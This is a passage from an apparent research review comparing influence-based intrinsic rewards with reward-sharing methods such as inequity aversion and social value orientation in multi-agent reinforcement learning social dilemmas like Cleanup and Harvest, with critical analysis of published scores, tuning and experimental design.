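Here EITI did better than EDTI in the three-door task, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, so the ranking of these methods isn't very stable. Fayad and Ibrahim's method also includes a bonus for trying new combinations of actions, which may explain much of its lead. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a teammate is doing well, because the gap is zero when a teammate reliably earns nothing and its value estimate correctly predicts this.

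*PIMAEX* (2025) combines the original influence reward with EDTI's measure and adds a term that multiplies k's influence on j by j's reward. If k's influence on j is 0.368 and j then eats an apple, this term is 0.368. If j is instead fined 50, the term is −18.4, so k no longer gains by frightening j into the path of a beam. But the term uses j's whole reward rather than the difference k made to it, so it is still positive if k distracts j from three apples and j eats only one.

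### Influence over several steps

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for teams, addresses two problems together: a useful action may take several steps to have an effect, and a strong effect may be harmful. In the paper's example, several predators chase a prey. One predator can step aside so that another reaches a better position a few moves later, or it can block the other and force it to change course. Blocking has the larger immediate effect, but it makes the team less likely to catch the prey.

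MAGIC uses a learned model of the environment to simulate three steps following the action an agent took and each of 64 alternatives. It measures how much the teammates' situations differ, then multiplies this score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the team's prospects have just improved by more than expected.

The table shows average returns in the predator–prey task. All the methods use the same underlying learning algorithm. SCIC is an earlier method that measures causal influence over a single step.

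| Method | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Jaques and colleagues' influence reward | 42.9 | 26.8 |
| SCIC | 45.4 | 34.9 |
| MAGIC, one step only | 41.8 | not tested |
| MAGIC without the gate | 47.3 | not tested |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | 51.2 |

The original influence reward ignores harm, but it still did better than no influence reward. Looking several steps ahead helped more than the gate did. Limiting MAGIC to one step lowered the return by 15.8 points, and removing the gate lowered it by 10.3. The model's errors build up as it looks further ahead, though, and with ten steps the return fell to 44.6.

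The gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but never turns it into a penalty. When the team's normalised advantage is 0, the gate lets through half the influence reward, and at −1 it still lets through 27 per cent. The gate also depends on the whole team's result, so an agent that got in a teammate's way can keep most of its influence reward if the others did well. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, but it scored slightly worse, at 55.9.

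This solution depends on having a team reward. In a social dilemma, each agent has its own reward, so the training procedure would have to combine them to determine whether the group had benefited. An agent could base the gate on its own reward without seeing the others'. But if it used a threat to drive a rival away from an apple and ate the apple itself, the gate would open wide and the agent would be rewarded for the threat.

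| Method | What an agent influences | Does it check whether the influence is useful? | Whose rewards does the check use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence with an MOA | Others' next actions | No | None |
| EITI | Where others end up | No | None |
| EDTI | Others' expected returns | Yes | The influenced agent's |
| Fayad and Ibrahim | Gaps between teammates' values and targets | Partly | The influenced agents' |
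| *PIMAEX* | Others' actions and expected returns | Yes | The influenced agent's |
| MAGIC | Teammates' situations over several steps | Yes | The team's |

Other recent methods reward an agent's effect on the environment or on what the team discovers. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how an action changes the parts of the environment that respond directly to actions, weighting some more than others. This avoids crediting agents for changes that would have happened anyway. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) compares what the team observes with what it would have observed if one agent had been inactive, and rewards that agent for its distinctive contribution. Both methods are for cooperative teams, so they don't test whether rewarding influence can overcome a conflict of interest.

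### Learning about agents that are often out of sight

An MOA can predict other agents only if it has enough examples of what they do. Jaques and colleagues thought their method might encourage agents to stay near each other, because an agent earns the influence reward only for agents it can see. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, questioned whether modelling others brings agents together. In their experiments, agents that trained a model of others met them no more often than agents without one. Prediction is difficult, and an agent that gains nothing from it early on may neglect it.

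They therefore reward an agent directly for keeping others in view. In the adaptive version, this reward grows when the agent's task performance falls or when its predictions are poor. The reward doesn't use the other agents' rewards, policies or observations.

They tested it in a game where two agents must reach landmarks of their own colour, but neither can see its own colour, so each relies on the other's messages. The learning agent's partner had a fixed policy, and the agents could see each other only when close enough. The team reward is the negative of the average distance to the landmarks, so closer to zero is better.

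| Agent | Team reward | Error in predicting the partner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of others only | −17.39 | 1.224 |
| Model and influence reward | −17.18 | 1.118 |
| Model and reward for keeping others in view | −16.82 | 0.844 |
| Model and adaptive reward for keeping others in view | −16.64 | 0.861 |
| Model, influence reward and reward for keeping others in view | −16.53 | 0.786 |

The influence reward improved predictions a little, but a direct reward for keeping the partner in view improved them much more. Combining the two gave the best average result. Combining the visibility reward with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations did almost as well (−16.56), so the gain doesn't seem to be specific to influence. The partner's policy was also fixed, which makes it easier to learn than one that changes during training.

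## How the two approaches compare in experiments

Jaques and colleagues claim that influence agents match or beat the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, which can see each other's rewards. They base this claim on the final collective returns below. The percentages show how far each score is above or below that of the inequity-averse agents.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest | Cleanup, against benchmark | Harvest, against benchmark |
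|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward only | 89 | 485 | −68% | −35% |
| Inequity aversion (benchmark) | 275 | 750 | | |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 | −31% | +43% |
| Influential messages | 166 | 951 | −40% | +27% |
| Influence with an MOA | 392 | 588 | +43% | −22% |

All three versions of the influence reward beat ordinary A3C in both games. Compared with inequity aversion, the basic and communication versions score higher in Harvest and lower in Cleanup, and the MOA version does the opposite. Jaques and colleagues call their agents' performance "similar or superior", which is generous because one version scored 166 where inequity aversion scored 275. They also write, in discussing the MOA, that influence agents exceed the earlier inequity aversion scores while seeing only each other's actions. For the MOA version, this is true only in Cleanup.

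The benchmark has a similar weakness. Each kind of inequity aversion worked well in only one game, so the scores of 275 and 750 probably come from agents with different preferences. Influence wins both games, 392 to 275 and 1,073 to 750, if a designer can pick a different kind of inequity aversion for each. The table doesn't give separate scores for each kind, so it doesn't show how influence compares with a single kind used in both games.

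### Scores from two different papers

Jaques and colleagues took the inequity-aversion scores from the earlier work instead of retraining the agents. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers, so a copying error is unlikely. Both papers also use A3C and groups of five agents. But comparing 392 with 275 tells us about the methods only if the rest of the training was similar, and several parts of it differed or are unknown.

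| | Inequity aversion, 2018 | Influence, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs to the agents | Everyone's smoothed rewards | Others' latest actions, or messages |
| Tuning | A sweep over the two penalty weights | A random search over learning rate, exploration and each method's own settings |
| Training runs | Not stated | Five per setting |
| Discarded runs | Not stated | Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples |
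| Published results | Learning curves | Learning curves and final scores |

Ordinary A3C's score in the 2018 experiments would help show whether the two set-ups were comparable. They probably were if it scored close to 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. If it scored only 50 in Cleanup, then reaching 275 was a larger improvement than it appears from the table. However, Hughes and colleagues plot this baseline without giving a final number, and the 2019 table has only one row for A3C.

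Some of the influence agents' lead over the benchmark may also come from seeing the others' actions, which helped even without an influence reward. The inequity-averse agents saw everyone's recent rewards instead.

The scores are harder to compare because the best training settings varied a lot between methods. For example, A3C gives agents a small bonus for varying their choices. In Cleanup, the best weight on this bonus was 0.00176 for ordinary A3C and 0.000248 for basic influence, about a seventh as large. A fair test would tune this weight just as thoroughly for inequity-averse agents.

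The scores seem to use the same unit, although the descriptions are confusing. Jaques and colleagues describe theirs as the collective reward over the last 50 agent steps, but the numbers make sense as episode totals averaged over the end of training. They can't be totals for 50 steps of play, because five agents that each ate an apple at every step would collect only 250.

These totals include fines, which greatly reduced the scores of Hughes and colleagues' agents in Harvest. At 51 per hit, the gap of 323 between basic influence and inequity aversion equals fewer than seven hits per episode. We can't tell from the final scores whether the influence agents looked after the apples better or ate a similar number and fined each other less.

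### Less access to rewards, more access to policies

The two influence versions that beat the benchmark in Harvest use centralised training. They use other agents' policies but not their rewards.

In a group of five, an inequity-averse agent needs four numbers at each step, the rewards of the other agents. The basic influence calculation needs 32 to 40 sets of action probabilities per step in its best Cleanup setting, which has one influencer and four other agents. For every action the influencer could take, the training procedure computes each of the other four agents' action probabilities, and the 2018 versions of the games have eight to ten possible actions.

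This exchange seems likely to help with privacy in few situations. Agents with different owners are unlikely to share their policy networks, and a developer that owns all the agents can usually read their rewards too. Unlike inequity aversion, though, the basic version doesn't need rewards in a common unit, which is a practical advantage.

The communication version also uses the other agents' policies, and it adds a message channel that the inequity-averse agents didn't have. Its lead over them in Harvest, 951 to 750, therefore reflects the channel, the influence reward and any other differences between the two papers. Agents with a channel but no influence reward are a fairer baseline for judging the influence reward, but they don't see other agents' rewards.

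Only the MOA version tests whether agents can cooperate when they observe each other's actions but not each other's rewards or policies. In Cleanup, it beat inequity aversion by 117. In Harvest, it did worse than inequity aversion, improving on ordinary A3C by 103, about 39 per cent of the improvement that inequity aversion made.

### Best settings and discarded runs

Reporting only the best of many settings tends to exaggerate how good a method is, because some settings do well by luck.

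If researchers test 20 equally good settings with five runs each, the best average will typically be too high by about 0.84 times the standard deviation of single runs. If that standard deviation were 30 per cent of the mean, the winning score would be about 25 per cent too high. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds would remove this bias.

The same problem affects ordinary A3C and probably the 2018 benchmark, so it doesn't necessarily favour influence. But it has a larger effect on methods whose results vary more and on those that get more trials. The extra settings for basic influence were the number of influencers, the weight on influence, how gradually that weight increased, the measure of influence and whether the influenced agents also received the reward.

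The runs discarded in Harvest had very high collective returns, so removing them lowered the average instead of inflating it. Jaques and colleagues say that the earlier work discarded such runs too, though the 2018 paper doesn't mention doing so. If the benchmark includes them, the score of 750 is too high and the influence agents did better than the table suggests.

Under this rule, the Harvest scores measure how well a method works when every agent learns to collect apples, not how well it works on average across all runs. If one method often leaves an agent unable to collect apples, discarding those runs hides a serious failure. To judge this, we would need to know how many runs were discarded for each method.

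### Two replies from the authors

Jaques and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their influence agents still did better on collective return multiplied by equality, and on averages over each method's five best settings.

Both analyses support the claim that agents do better with an influence reward than without one. But they compare the influence agents with ordinary A3C agents and with versions that lack the influence reward, not with inequity-averse agents, so they don't show whether rewarding influence works better than letting agents see each other's rewards.

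Equality would be especially relevant in that comparison, because inequity-averse agents have a direct incentive to avoid unequal rewards. The influence agents would keep their lead on the equality-weighted measure only if their equality was more than about 70 per cent of the inequity-averse agents', both for MOA agents in Cleanup (275/392) and for basic influence agents in Harvest (750/1,073). The 2019 table doesn't include equality, so we can't tell whether they exceeded that threshold.

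The comparison between agents with and without an influence reward doesn't fully isolate the effect of that reward either. In the MOA experiment, both groups trained a network to predict others' actions, but their best settings gave this task very different weights.

| Best setting | Cleanup, no influence reward | Cleanup, influence reward | Harvest, no influence reward | Harvest, influence reward |
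|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on learning to predict | 1.3 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| Learns only from agents in view | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight on influence | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.52 |

The influence agents put about eleven times as much weight on prediction in Cleanup and about six times as much in Harvest. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare each method at its best, since an agent that uses its predictions to calculate a reward needs them to be accurate. But it means the gain may not come from the influence reward alone. A further test could switch off the influence reward and leave the influence agents' other settings unchanged.

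### Agents trained on everyone's reward

The 2019 paper does include agents that use others' rewards and learn with the same algorithm as the influence agents. Jaques and colleagues trained each agent k on

r_k = e_k + η Σⱼ eⱼ

where e_k is its own environmental reward, the sum covers the other agents' rewards, and η sets how much they count. They tried values of η from 0 to 2, along with the settings they had tuned for the other methods. The best value was 0.85 in both games. In a group of five, an agent's own apple then has a weight of 1 out of a total of 1 + 4 × 0.85 = 4.4, or about 23 per cent. These agents were close to sharing all their rewards, which would give each agent a weight of 20 per cent.

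The agents earned a higher collective return than selfish agents in both games, but in Cleanup some of them earned nothing, as did some of Mohamed and colleagues' prosocial agents with true rewards.

This control is closer to a fair test than the inequity-aversion scores, because the same team trained both groups. It should have a row in the comparison table, but the paper shows only learning curves for these agents, averaged over the five best settings with five runs each. We know that using everyone's rewards beats ordinary A3C on the collective return, but without final scores we can't quantify the difference from influence.

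The control also shows that inequity aversion is a rather weak benchmark in Harvest, so it can't represent every method that uses others' rewards. Wei and colleagues varied concern for others and the preference for equality separately in that game. In pairs, making agents less selfish removed the decline in performance. In groups of five, a stronger preference for equality only reduced the decline, and they concluded that fairness alone isn't enough there. The comparison is imperfect because the group sizes differ, but Mohamed and colleagues also found that, with seven agents and true rewards in Harvest, a value orientation worked far better than inequity aversion.

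Basic influence may therefore beat inequity aversion in Harvest and still lose to a better use of the same reward information.

### Reruns on the open-source games

Open-source versions of Cleanup and Harvest make the experiments easier to repeat, but independent reproductions of the 2019 scores with A3C are hard to find. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote the original code, with help from Hughes, Leibo and others in reproducing the games.

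In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tested several kinds of agents in both games and proposed a reward that combines curiosity with empowerment. Curiosity rewards an agent for finding things it can't yet predict, and empowerment rewards it for having control over what happens next. This is closely related to the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which they describe as a social form of empowerment.

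Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that extra rewards of this kind significantly changed the results when agents learned with PPO. PPO also failed in Harvest. The gains may therefore depend on the learning algorithm, but this isn't strong evidence against rewarding influence, because Heemskerk didn't tune the settings. In the 2019 experiments, the best influence weight for versions using the KL divergence ranged from 0.62 to 4.83. An agent with an untuned weight could easily have too little incentive to influence others, or so much that it neglected the apples.

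It is also unclear how closely the public code matches the code that produced the published scores. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a copy of the public code posted by the GitHub user timf34, includes learning curves for untuned PPO and a note that A3C is still untested. The 2019 results used A3C, so they probably came from a different implementation.

The copy offers both methods. Users can train five agents with an MOA, or train inequity-averse agents with the penalty weights from 2018 (α = 5 and β = 0.05). But the two run on different training libraries, so running both scripts would compare the libraries as well as the rewards.

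The original repository may not be the best place for new experiments. According to SourcePulse's automated summary, *sequential_social_dilemma_games*, the repository's maintainers have marked it as deprecated and recommend Melting Pot, a larger collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind.

### A later comparison under one protocol

Researchers often cite both approaches as solutions to Cleanup without comparing them. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), for example, lists inequity aversion, social value orientation and social influence as routes to cooperation in the game, but doesn't rank them.

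In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023), Xiang, Cross and colleagues set out to compare the two approaches directly. They trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, gave every agent a 15-by-15 view and searched for the best settings for each method. The agents that used others' rewards had a social value orientation. The influence agents used a model of other agents (MOA), and all five received the influence reward. All the agents learned with independent PPO, except for one group that shared a policy.

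The paper shows returns only in graphs, but the text describes the ranking. The last column gives how many training steps each group took to reach its best result in Cleanup.

| Agents | Information shared in training | Return in Cleanup | Return in Harvest | Steps to best Cleanup result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | None | Lowest | Similar to most others | 762,000 |
| Curiosity | None | Slightly above own reward only | Similar to most others | 348,000 |
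| Influence with an MOA | None | Slightly above own reward only | Similar to most others | 726,000 |
| Shared policy network | Everyone's experience | Above all groups that shared nothing | Clearly lowest | 255,000 |
| Value orientation, all at 30° | Realised rewards | Above all groups that shared nothing | Highest, by a small margin | 258,000 |
| Value orientation, mixed around 75° | Realised rewards | Highest, by a large margin | Similar to most others | 222,000 |

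In Cleanup, agents that could see other agents' rewards clearly did better than agents rewarded for influence. The influence reward improved only a little on ordinary learning and did about as well as curiosity, which has nothing to do with other agents, so it may have helped mainly by encouraging exploration. In Harvest, the two approaches did not differ substantially.

The results in Cleanup also suggest why reward access helped. Groups that cleaned more waste earned more (correlation 0.88). Both the curious agents and the mixed value-orientation agents split into three that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate, but the value-orientation agents performed these roles better and specialised more. The value-orientation reward gave cleaners a reason to keep cleaning even though others would eat the apples, whereas an influence reward does so only if cleaning changes what others do.

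This reverses the 2019 result for the MOA version in Cleanup, although the benchmarks differ. Xiang and colleagues didn't test inequity aversion. Their best group was strongly altruistic, and McKee and colleagues had already found that mixed groups at around 75° did very well in Cleanup. Influence with an MOA could beat inequity aversion and lose to altruism in the same game.

There are several reasons to treat the 2023 results as preliminary, as Xiang and colleagues do themselves:

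- **Training was short.** The limit of one million steps amounts to 500 episodes in Cleanup and 1,000 in Harvest. In Harvest, the influence agents had their best result after 966,000 steps, so they may still have been improving. This explanation is less convincing in Cleanup, where they trained for another 274,000 steps without beating their best result.
- **The scores favour lucky moments.** Each group had up to 200 checkpoints during training, and its score came from the one that did best on the test episodes. There were only five test episodes, so groups with erratic performance had more to gain from this selection.
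- **The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs.** If each result comes from one group of agents, a good or bad start could have affected the ranking.
- **The influence formula may contain a mistake.** As printed, it measures how an agent's action is related to another agent's action at the same step, when neither has had time to react. The original MOA version uses the other agent's next action. Xiang and colleagues say that they followed the original set-up, so this could be only a slip in the notation.

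With reward access, a designer would have to choose a new level of altruism for each game, because the best average orientation for mixed groups was 75° in Cleanup and only 15° in Harvest. The influence agents in the 2019 experiments had a similar problem, since the best influence weight for the MOA version was about four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup.

### An experiment that would settle the question

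To find out which approach works better, researchers would have to train every kind of agent themselves, with the same game versions, learning algorithm, network and basic inputs. They would also need controls that separate the effect of having information from the effect of how an agent uses it.

| Agents | Extra information about others | What the group would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Latest actions | The starting point for all the others |
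| Own reward, with a bonus for varied actions | Latest actions | The effect of extra exploration |
| Own reward, also trains an MOA | Latest actions | The effect of learning to predict others |
| Influence with an MOA | Latest actions | The effect of rewarding influence |
| Basic influence | Latest actions and policies | The value of reading policies |
| Inequity aversion | Latest actions and realised rewards | The effect of comparing rewards |
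| Prosocial reward | Latest actions and realised rewards | The effect of caring about others' rewards |
| Prosocial reward with estimates | Latest actions and observations | The cost of estimating rewards |

The exploration control matters because an agent earns no influence reward if it always does the same thing. Influence agents therefore have to vary their behaviour, which alone might help them discover that cleaning makes apples grow. If agents with a simple bonus for varied actions did equally well, the effect on other agents would not explain the gain.

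Each method should get the same number of tuning trials. For inequity aversion, the trials should vary the two penalty weights as well as the learning rate and the exploration bonus. Researchers could first tune each method separately for each game, then look for one setting that works in both. This would show whether influence or reward access is more robust, which can't be determined from the 2019 table because the best method differs between games.

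The final scores should come from new runs, and researchers should report every run, including those in which an agent never learned to eat. They would also need more than five runs per method. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is

n ≈ 16 (σ/d)²

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference researchers want to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If σ is 30 per cent of the average score, detecting a difference of 20 per cent takes about 36 runs per method. Five runs would reliably reveal only differences of about 54 per cent, more than the largest lead that influence had over inequity aversion.

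Researchers should report the collective return along with equality, the poorest agent's return, the number of apples eaten and the number of beam hits. The last two would show whether a group earned more in Harvest because it preserved apples or just because agents fined each other less often with the beam.

Jaques and colleagues' claim would have its strongest support if influence agents with an MOA matched the best agents with reward access in both games. If only basic influence agents matched them, the result would apply mainly to developers who can read every agent's policy. Researchers could also test agents that both see others' realised rewards and receive an influence reward. If those agents did better than agents with only one of the two, a developer with access to all the rewards would still have a reason to reward influence.
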